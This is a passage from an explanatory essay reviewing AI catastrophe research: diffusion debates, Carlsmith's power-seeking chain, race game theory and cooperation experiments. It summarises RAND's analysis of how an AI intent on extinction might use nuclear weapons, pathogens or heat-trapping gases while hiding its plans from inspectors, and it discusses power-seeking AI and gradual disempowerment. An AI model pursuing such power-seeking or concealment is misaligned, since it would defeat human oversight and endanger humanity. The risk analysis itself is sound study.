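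Slow diffusion is a good defence against technologies that must spread widely to do damage. It does much less against a first strike or a disastrous experiment, because one government or laboratory can cause either. The danger in AI 2027 likewise begins inside a single company. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to show that an AI in one laboratory could not quickly gain great power. The outline in *AI as Normal Technology* gives part of their answer, which is that "superintelligence", as usually described, is incoherent. If they are wrong about that, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy offers little protection.

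The events of 2025 and 2026 support each side on different points. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons is progress in invention, which the essay's argument allows for, so it is little evidence about diffusion. METR's trial with programmers supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI that did well on tests slowed the programmers down.

Other evidence counts against slow diffusion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 slightly exceeded even AI 2027's forecast, and METR now has trouble finding programmers who will work without AI. Programmers, at least, have changed their habits within a year or two. But they can easily test an AI's work and need no licence to use it, so they are probably among the fastest adopters. Similarly fast adoption in medicine or in running power grids would be much stronger evidence.

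*AI is not normal technology*, a rebuttal posted on LessWrong in 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the reasons for its popularity aren't evidence of how fast hospitals or governments will adopt AI.

### Several catastrophes close together

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024), a Stanford study, tried to calculate how many catastrophes it would take to ruin the world economy by 2075. It started with five stories: an economic boom that ends in a crash, a climate disaster, runaway AI, leaks of synthetic organisms and a world war. The modellers turned each into growth rates for 19 indicators, such as output and trade, and then combined the stories. They based the length of a crisis on the Great Depression, so its effects last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years.

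The simulated economy recovered within 25 years of any single catastrophe, but after several in quick succession it had not recovered by 2075. The number needed depends on how the catastrophes interact. If their damage simply adds up, severe effects begin with five to seven. If they make each other somewhat worse, three to five are enough to set the world on a path towards extinction. The conclusion puts the number at "two or more".

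The modellers largely chose this result when they set the growth rates. For a single catastrophe, they usually reduced growth without making it negative. Their "high" setting changes the growth rate by 50 per cent, so an economy that would have grown by 3 per cent a year grows by 1.5 per cent and is still 45 per cent larger after 25 years. For combined catastrophes, they made growth negative and allowed only a "minimal rebound" before 2075. An economy that shrinks by 3 per cent a year loses more than half its output in 25 years. The modellers therefore assumed the failure to recover, and this is the weakest assumption in the study.

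The results for single catastrophes also have problems. In the runaway AI story, AI takes over key institutions, yet output climbs steeply. In the story about synthetic organisms, the leaks poison drinking water and the Earth succumbs, but output stays at or above its normal path because the modellers disregarded the long-term ecological effects. In the world war, output falls to a fifth of its 2025 level in 2070 and barely returns to the 2025 level by 2075, which would require growth of about 38 per cent a year while government was collapsing. The model measures economic growth and leaves out deaths, so its recoveries don't show that a single catastrophe would be survivable. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* itself warns against dismissing single risks.

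The idea behind the study is still reasonable. A country can rebuild after a war partly because others can lend it money and sell it food, which they can't do if they are in crisis too. But one technology could cause the cluster of disasters that the study treats as separate events. If banks, hospitals and power companies all relied on the same AI model, one fault could disrupt all three at once.

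### From collapse to extinction

People who estimate the chance of "doom" from AI often mean different things by it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. One researcher puts the chance at 99.99 per cent and another considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, a gap that may come partly from differing definitions.

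The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a study in 2025 that considered only human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed with nuclear weapons, with diseases or by changing the climate.

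They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI fired all the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. Some people would survive the nuclear winter.

Diseases were a plausible threat, but killing everyone with them would be difficult. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to repopulate the world. It would have to kill 99.9999 per cent to reduce the survivors to about 8,000. The team thought that a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone they reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.

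Ordinary global warming would also leave survivors, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The AI would have to do this without inspectors noticing.

In all three cases, the team thought the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its plans, and the ability to keep operating after society had broken down. Vermeer says none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

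The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported the work as three simulations, but Vermeer describes an analysis of what each technology could physically do, with no simulated governments responding. The study's weakest assumption is that the three known threats cover what a very capable AI might use. A new weapon could change the answer, although nobody can analyse a weapon that doesn't exist. The study also set collapse aside from the start, so its finding on nuclear weapons is consistent with the famine estimates for nuclear winter.

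*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), covers a wider range of outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain real influence over their future. It examines how an AI failure, misuse or a careless race could lead to each outcome, and which safeguards would have to fail. Unlike RAND's route to extinction, many of these paths don't require anyone to intend harm. People might hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a good reason, until they could no longer take them back.

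Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no escape, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

They put no numbers into it. As an illustration, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, a 20 per cent chance that it would lead to a permanent loss, and a 1 per cent chance of gradual disempowerment. The total is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.01, or 3 per cent. Better plans for recovery would reduce the risk from catastrophe but might not change the risk of gradual disempowerment.

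Their approach studies the steps separately and then joins the results. The joining is its weakest point, as they partly acknowledge, because how quickly a city recovers from a power failure is weak evidence of how the world would recover from a global disaster. Permanence is even harder to establish, since a society that has not recovered after 200 years might still do so later. Their "irreversible collapse" is therefore a stricter standard than the collapse discussed here, which has to last but not for ever.

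### Multiplying the steps

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered one such chain, in which AI systems seek power that their makers never meant them to have. He estimated the chance of each step happening by 2070, given that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
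| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

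In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the estimates for each step can produce a rise of about that size. Raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent doubles the product to about 10 per cent. Few people could say whether 40 or 46 per cent is the better estimate for a step, so the result is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

Critics object that this method tends to make risks look too small. Forecasters rarely give any step a probability above about 90 per cent, so they can lower the final estimate by splitting the story into more steps. Ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to about 35 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

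The mistake is easiest to see with safeguards. Suppose a company has two safeguards, and each fails in 10 per cent of emergencies. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 per cent of emergencies. But if both depend on the same power supply or the same tired staff, the second might fail in 60 per cent of the cases where the first has failed, so both would fail in 6 per cent of emergencies. Similarly, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, many protections have failed, and a forecaster who forgets this will underestimate the chance of the next step.

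A single chain also leaves out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith's list, for example, does not include misuse by terrorists. If four independent routes each had a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the steps don't have to be independent. Multiplying their probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes the earlier steps have happened, and Carlsmith defined his that way. Correlation is therefore a reason to check the individual estimates, and other routes to disaster are a reason to add more chains, but forecasters can still multiply the probabilities within each chain. The method can also exaggerate a risk if a forecaster leaves out a step that would usually stop the disaster or gives a middling probability to something very unlikely.

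Writing down the steps also lets people who reach different totals see where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object most to the fifth step, because they expect institutions to contain the damage. Somebody impressed by recent progress might raise the probability of the first step from 65 to 95 per cent, but that change alone would raise the total from 5.1 to just 7.5 per cent. The second step depends less on the technology than on the incentives of the companies and governments that would deploy it.

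## What rational actors would do in a dangerous race

To gauge the incentives to build and deploy a dangerous technology, economists have asked when a perfectly rational actor would stop. Even a single decision-maker for all of humanity might accept a large risk, and rivals usually accept a larger one. A simulated race could therefore end in ruin even if every actor in it is rational.

### One decision-maker for everyone

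In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied how long a society should run a technology that makes it richer but might wipe it out. Suppose the technology raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. When people stop developing it, they keep the income they have reached and the danger ends.

Let *v* be the value people place on a year of life, as a multiple of what they consume in that year. Another year of development permanently raises consumption by 10 per cent, but its 1 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as permanently losing *v* per cent of consumption. A rational society therefore continues until *v* reaches 10, so it should start if *v* is 6 today.

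The right time to stop depends on how fast *v* rises as people get richer. The table compares two measures of well-being, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| | Well-being = 6 + ln *c* | Well-being = 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of wealth | Every doubling adds the same amount | Well-being can never exceed 7 |
| Value of life, *v* | 6 + ln *c* | 7*c* − 1 |
| Development stops after | 40 years | 4.5 years |
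| Consumption by then | 55 times today's | 1.6 times today's |
| Chance of extinction by then | 33 per cent | 4 per cent |

Both societies reason perfectly and agree about the danger. One accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other stops within five years, because they value extra wealth differently. Jones also considers technology that saves lives, for example by curing diseases. This strengthens the case for continuing, because both the gains and the losses are counted in lives.

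Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that people become willing to pay more for safety as *v* rises. At a *v* of 6, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth about 6 per cent of consumption, and at a *v* of 10 it is worth about 10 per cent of a larger income. A richer society may therefore buy so much safety that the danger falls, and faster growth might reduce the total risk by bringing that point closer. But this requires someone to buy safety on everyone's behalf, because a firm or state that acts alone bears the whole cost of caution while its rivals share the benefit.

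### Rivals who cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built one of the first formal models of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to build in. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster is.

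Suppose skill and safety both range from 0 to 1, a winner with safety of 0.5 has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and each of two teams thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both will choose safety of 0.5. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning from 0.50 to about 0.51, but lower the chance that its AI is safe from 0.50 to 0.49, so it would gain nothing.

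With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so adding 0.01 to that chance improves it by 5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when there are two teams. Each team therefore benefits from reducing safety until it falls to 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although the teams are no more reckless by nature.

Teams that know more about each other's skill take more risk. A team that knows it leads by 0.3 can set its safety as high as 0.3 without being overtaken, even by a rival with no safety at all. Two teams with random skill are on average a third apart, so the leader's safety averages a third and the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when they know nothing. Close races are the most dangerous, because a team that leads by 0.05 must give up almost all safety to be sure of staying ahead.

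How safely the teams act depends heavily on how much they value coming second. If a rival's safe victory were worth half as much as one's own, the team that leads by 0.3 could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the two teams that know nothing would take every precaution. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot slow down on condition that the others do the same.

### The "suicide region"

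Investors usually have a reason to wait when a project is risky and they can't undo it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reason disappears when a failure would ruin everyone. In his model, two players can each deploy an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do all human mental work. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other the follower. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *S* the follower's share of it, *π* the chance that the AI is safe, *D* each player's loss in a disaster and *I* the cost of deploying. The expected payoffs are

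Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two positions. For example, suppose the prize is 20, the follower gets none of it, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a disaster reduces each player's payoff by 100 and deploying reduces the leader's by 8. The leader's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and the follower's is −20. Leading is better by 8, even though the leader expects a loss. If a disaster reduces each player's payoff by 1,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −192 and −200, and leading is still better by 8.

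If a disaster means a loss of 100, a player prefers leading to following whenever the prize is worth more than 10, but can expect a profit only if it is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse, because only the threshold for profit rises. He concludes that even a frightening accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs.

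The conclusion depends on a payoff that the model leaves out. Tan calculates the follower's payoff on the assumption that the rival has deployed, but gives no payoff for the case in which nobody does. If that payoff is 0, waiting is better than deploying when the rival also waits (0 against −12), which makes this a coordination game like the one described at the start. If *q* is the chance that the rival will deploy, waiting is worth −20*q*, so a rational player waits as long as *q* is below 60 per cent. If a disaster subtracts 1,000 from the payoff, that threshold rises to 96 per cent. The size of the disaster therefore cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. Otherwise, a greater danger makes waiting more attractive.

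The prize also has to go almost entirely to the winner. If the follower gets a quarter of it, the prize must be worth 20 instead of 10 for leading to be better than following. If the two share it equally, neither has a reason to go first. Tan calculates that a follower's share of about 42 per cent would eliminate the suicide region in this example, and he recommends treaties that share the gains. He also proposes making developers post a deposit that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice each player's loss in a disaster, but he admits nobody could pay that if the disaster were global.

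His argument is stronger when each player thinks its own AI is the safer one. Suppose a player gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent. The player loses 30 on average if it lets the rival deploy, but only 28 if it deploys first, even if the prize is worth nothing. It would therefore go first purely to prevent something worse, and a larger disaster does speed up the race in this case. Both players can reason this way, though they can't both be right about whose system is safer. But this case also requires a rival who would otherwise deploy.

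Tan contrasts his result with a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. As he summarises it, they found that the race turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game once the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, since they describe the choice before a race begins and he describes a race already under way. But even during a race, a rival's deployment isn't necessarily certain. If each side can see the other stop and can respond, restraint may still be possible.

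### When a firm should stop

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model such a race in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the more advanced of the two firms' technologies and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Suppose first that a firm's rival makes no further progress. If another month of development would raise all of the firm's future profits by 8 per cent and carries a 5 per cent chance of losing them, the firm continues. If that chance rises to 8 per cent, the expected loss equals the gain and the firm stops. The size of the profits and the interest rate don't matter, because the gain and the loss are both shares of the same future income.

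This is the single decision-maker's rule with a *v* of 1, since a firm that cares only about money loses only its profits in a disaster. If those profits matched the gains to society, a society that values life at six times consumption would stop the same technology at a hazard of about 1.3 per cent a month. So a rational firm can carry on long after it would be rational for society to stop.

The next table uses one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, rescaled to months. Each month of development makes the whole prize about 3 per cent more valuable. A firm that advances while an equally advanced rival stands still also takes some of the rival's market share, which adds another 5 per cent. The hazard starts at 2 per cent a month and grows by about 4 per cent a month, so it rises from 2 to 2.08 per cent in the first month.

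| Who decides | Monthly gain when development stops | Development stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of both firms | 3 per cent | 10 months | 22 per cent |
| A firm whose rival never got started | 4.3 per cent | 19 months | 44 per cent |
| Two level rivals | 8 per cent | 35 months | 78 per cent |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, the more advanced firm stops between the second and third rows. In the equilibrium they calculate for values like these, both firms continue to the upper limit.

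Working backwards shows why the race ends after 35 months. From that point, a firm left alone in the race would choose to stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Stopping no longer means falling behind, so neither firm has a reason to continue.

Rational rivals stop in this example, but only after running a 78 per cent risk of disaster. Each counts the market share it hopes to take from the other as a gain, but both advance equally fast, so neither gains any. Critics who say that rational actors would stop are correct about this model, but it doesn't follow that those actors would be safe.

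### Slow news and doubtful rivals

The limit depends on how soon each firm learns that its rival has stopped. If there is a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground and is still exposed to the danger while its rival races on. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes because neither expects to gain by stopping alone.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate the critical delay for a simple case. Let *α* be the yearly growth in profit from a firm's own progress, *β* the yearly loss from its rival's, *λ* the hazard rate and *r* the interest rate. An endless race is an equilibrium only if news takes on average longer than

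(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*rα*)

In their example, *α* is 50 per cent, *β* is 25 per cent, *r* is 10 per cent and the hazard rate is 1. If their unit of time is a year, this hazard rate means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year, and the critical delay is 15 years. Rational firms facing this much danger can therefore tolerate very slow news. If news arrives faster than that, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm still prefers to stop second, so the race overshoots its limit. The overshoot shrinks as news gets faster.

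Doubt about the rival can do more damage. Suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9 per cent | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
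| 9 to 17 per cent | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17 per cent | They may still race for ever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows |

If two rational firms each give the other a 50 per cent chance of being rational, the chance that they race for ever is at most about 4 per cent. The firms need so little confidence in each other's rationality because the danger in the example is extreme. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium unless each gives the other at least about a 38 per cent chance of being rational.

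The 4 per cent figure applies only when both firms are rational. Trust allows rational firms to stop, but a firm that never stops will cause the disaster whatever its rival does. If each firm independently has a 50 per cent chance of being that type, there will be at least one such firm in 75 per cent of cases.

Better monitoring can at first make things worse. Firms with little trust in each other might still agree to stop on the same day, but faster news reduces what a firm loses by breaking the agreement and racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. In the example, if each firm gives the other an 8 per cent chance of being rational, the agreement fails once the average delay in news drops below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay drops below about seven months.

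This model is compatible with the one by Armstrong and his colleagues, in which information made the race more dangerous, because the two deal with different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn about skill, which each uses to judge how much safety it can maintain and still compete when it makes its single choice. Fudenberg and Koh look at news that a rival has stopped, which lets a firm make its own restraint depend on the rival's. An inspection system that reveals how far each side has got, but can't confirm that it has stopped, might therefore do more harm than good.

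This reasoning also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the danger continues because the technology already exists, stopping only spares a firm further increases in it. The firm then stops when its proportional gain falls to *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *r* is the interest rate, *λ* is the hazard and *λ*′ is the hazard's yearly increase. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a hazard that rises by one point a year, this threshold is about 7 per cent when the hazard is 10 per cent and about 2 per cent when it is 40 per cent. A firm that gains 5 per cent a year would therefore stop at the lower hazard but continue at the higher one, where it has so little left to lose.

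### Keeping pace with safety research

Real firms can slow down and speed up again instead of stopping for good, so *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each firm choose its speed at every moment, from zero to a fixed maximum. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of that maximum. The firms are safe while the more advanced one is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Whenever it is above that level, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the gap.

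The firms can race at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would make an endless race from the safety limit as costly as it is under the actual hazard rate, which may rise. The outcome depends on two cut-offs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 6 per cent, and the same progress by its rival lowers it by 3 per cent.

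| Equilibrium | Hazard per year if safety advances at half of full speed | Hazard per year if safety advances at 90 per cent of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below 1.5 per cent | Below 0.3 per cent |
| Racing or pacing | 1.5 to 3 per cent | 0.3 to 0.6 per cent |
| Pacing only | Above 3 per cent | Above 0.6 per cent |

The lower cut-off is the extra growth the two firms would get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below it, both prefer to race. The upper cut-off is what a leading firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above that, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even if the rival never does. Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs because pacing then sacrifices less growth.

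In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both are better off pacing, and they can keep it up if each threatens to race for ever once the other races. The threat is credible because racing is each firm's best response to a rival that races. But if both expect a race from the start, neither can end it by slowing down alone.

"Pacing only" means that firms following the pacing strategy have no reason to abandon it, and that racing from every starting point is no longer an equilibrium. But under this strategy, a leader still races if it is already too far ahead of safety research, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. The same firms might therefore race to disaster if they begin late, even if they would have paced forever from an earlier start.

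Firms often keep their best systems internal for months before releasing them. Another version of the model assumes that rivals see a firm's progress only after a fixed lag, and that the firm's profits and the danger also depend on what it has released. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lasting lead before its rivals react. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cut-off, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cut-off. Between the cut-offs, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. If safety advances at half speed and the interest rate is 5 per cent, that maximum is about two years for a constant hazard of 1.6 per cent a year, and about 11 years for a hazard of 2 per cent.

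Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger is just great enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. But the firms in their model cannot influence how fast safety research advances. If they could, each might leave the other to pay for it.

### How strong the forces might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the forces that make labs race. He models three labs in the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Each goes faster than the three would choose together, because it wants to win a commercial prize and because it ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others. The table shows what happens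 when one or both of these forces are removed.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Labs count all the danger they add, but still compete | 3.1 per cent | about 37 months | 33 per cent |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
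| Common rule for all labs | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement from a common rule. If labs already counted all the danger, removing the contest would lower the risk from 33 to 6 per cent, or only 39 per cent of the improvement. The average over both orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

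These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing power on research, rather than deriving the speed of the race from evidence about the prize. He shows that if labs do race this fast despite such danger, impatience and indifference to others' losses are not enough to explain it. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, so even the ranking of the two forces depends on a disputed probability.

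As in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, the number of competitors matters. With two labs, the period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53 per cent. With four or five, it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81 per cent. In this comparison, Gan keeps the industry's total danger at any given speed the same regardless of the number of labs, so the increase in risk comes from the labs' incentives.

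One lab can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This fall is about a quarter of the one the common rule achieves. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also has a modest effect. If every lab had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, each could still lose the prize to the others, and all of them would race faster. The risk would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed.

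Complete openness would work better in the model. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would share the consequences of its own research, so all would choose the coordinated pace. Gan warns that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing also helps foreign rivals.

The common rule also requires labs to cut capability research almost to nothing for more than five years. If they can delay by only 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47 per cent risk. The whole benefit of delay comes from safety research. If labs learned nothing about safety in the extra months, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down, because delay would only prolong the danger.

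### What somebody would have to observe

Some of the conditions that separate racing from stopping are much easier to measure than others. Delays in monitoring are among the easiest, and companies and governments can shorten them. Inspectors can check how many chips a company runs and test its unreleased systems. It is harder to confirm that a company has stopped looking for better methods, since a few researchers can keep looking without a large data centre.

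As the grading of AI 2027 showed, the leading American AI companies were close together in 2025, and more than one of them could attract customers. That counts against the idea that second place is worth nothing, at least for ordinary products. But Tan's argument concerns a future system that would give its owner power over everyone else, and today's sales provide little evidence about whether such a system is possible.

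Researchers can also test whether a safety method works on existing AI, but they can't yet measure how much a month of such work reduces the chance of losing control of a much more capable system. Gan's case for delay and Fudenberg and Koh's case for pacing both depend on the size of that reduction.

The hazard rate is the hardest to observe. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a forecasting group that gives a 25 per cent chance of an AI takeover by 2100. He uses 75 per cent for a race at full speed. These figures refer to different events and periods, but they leave room for sincere disagreement. The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models know the hazard, but a perfectly rational firm that thought it negligible would behave just like the type that never stops. To trust a rival, a firm therefore has to believe that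 the rival sees the same danger, and common knowledge of rationality doesn't guarantee that.

Statements by company leaders also don't settle whether the race is a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Players in either game would say this, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would secretly continue once their rivals had slowed down.

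## What small-group experiments show, and how far it carries

Models of a race assume rational players and work out what they would do. Experimenters put real people into a similar game, pay them according to the outcome and record their choices. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, they know exactly which choice is selfish, whereas nobody knows this for certain about a government or an AI company. In these games people cooperate more than selfish players would, but often not enough to prevent a shared loss. It is less clear how much we can learn about firms and states from students playing for a few euros.

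### Paying into a common pot

The standard test is the public goods game, in which players can keep their money or pay it into a pot that benefits everyone. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who contributed nothing. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens instead of 20. But if one player kept everything while the other three contributed everything, that player earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

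This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players, so selfish, rational players would contribute nothing. Playing ten rounds with the same partners should not change that. In the last round, players have no future cooperation to protect, so nobody contributes. Everyone can foresee this in the ninth round, so nobody contributes then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Real players start much higher. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which players began by giving 40 to 60 per cent of their money. By the last round, 73 per cent of players gave nothing.

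The 112 students in Fehr and Gächter's own experiment also played ten rounds in which they could punish each other. After seeing what each member had given, a player could pay to reduce another's earnings. One punishment point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round and cost the punisher 1 token. Ten points took away everything and cost 30 tokens. A selfish player would never pay for this, so the threat of punishment should make no difference. It made a large one:

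| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contribution in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| New partners each round, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New partners each round, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same partners throughout, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same partners throughout, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of the players gave all their tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same players gave nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended, whether the groups played with or without punishment first. Players punished those who gave least most heavily. In the groups that stayed together, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, losing about two-thirds of the round's earnings.

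Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, explain why giving declines when there is no punishment. Many people will cooperate if others do, but want to give slightly less than the others. If everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the round before, contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to about 1.3 by the tenth round, even though nobody in the group is purely selfish.

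People therefore help the group more than purely selfish actors would, since they give at their own expense and pay to punish those who don't. A simulation with purely selfish actors is too pessimistic about how such a game begins and about groups that can punish, but it is nearly right about where a group without punishment ends up.

### Reaching a target to avoid a shared loss

A catastrophe may strike all at once if a group does too little, so a pot that pays a little more with every token is a poor model of one. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a closer model in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players each started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gave at least €120 in total, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability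 they knew from the start.

An equal share of the target is €20 each. The table compares the two simplest outcomes with what the groups did.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Each keeps if all give €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
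| 10 per cent | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, a group would have done best by not trying to reach the target, so it would be wrong to call failures to reach it irrational.

The 90 per cent case is a coordination game. A player who expects the others to give €100 does better to give the missing €20 and keep €20 than to give nothing and keep €4 on average. If the others give nothing, a player cannot reach the target alone, so giving is pointless. Rational players with correct expectations would therefore either reach €120 or give nothing.

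Half of the groups paid in most of the money and just missed the target. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, a later theoretical paper on the game, describes this as the worst possible result and notes that contributions rose with the risk. The players did respond to the danger, but they could not talk to each other, and each could hope that somebody else would make up the last few euros.

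### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The players in that game knew exactly how much was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that an unknown threshold turned a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

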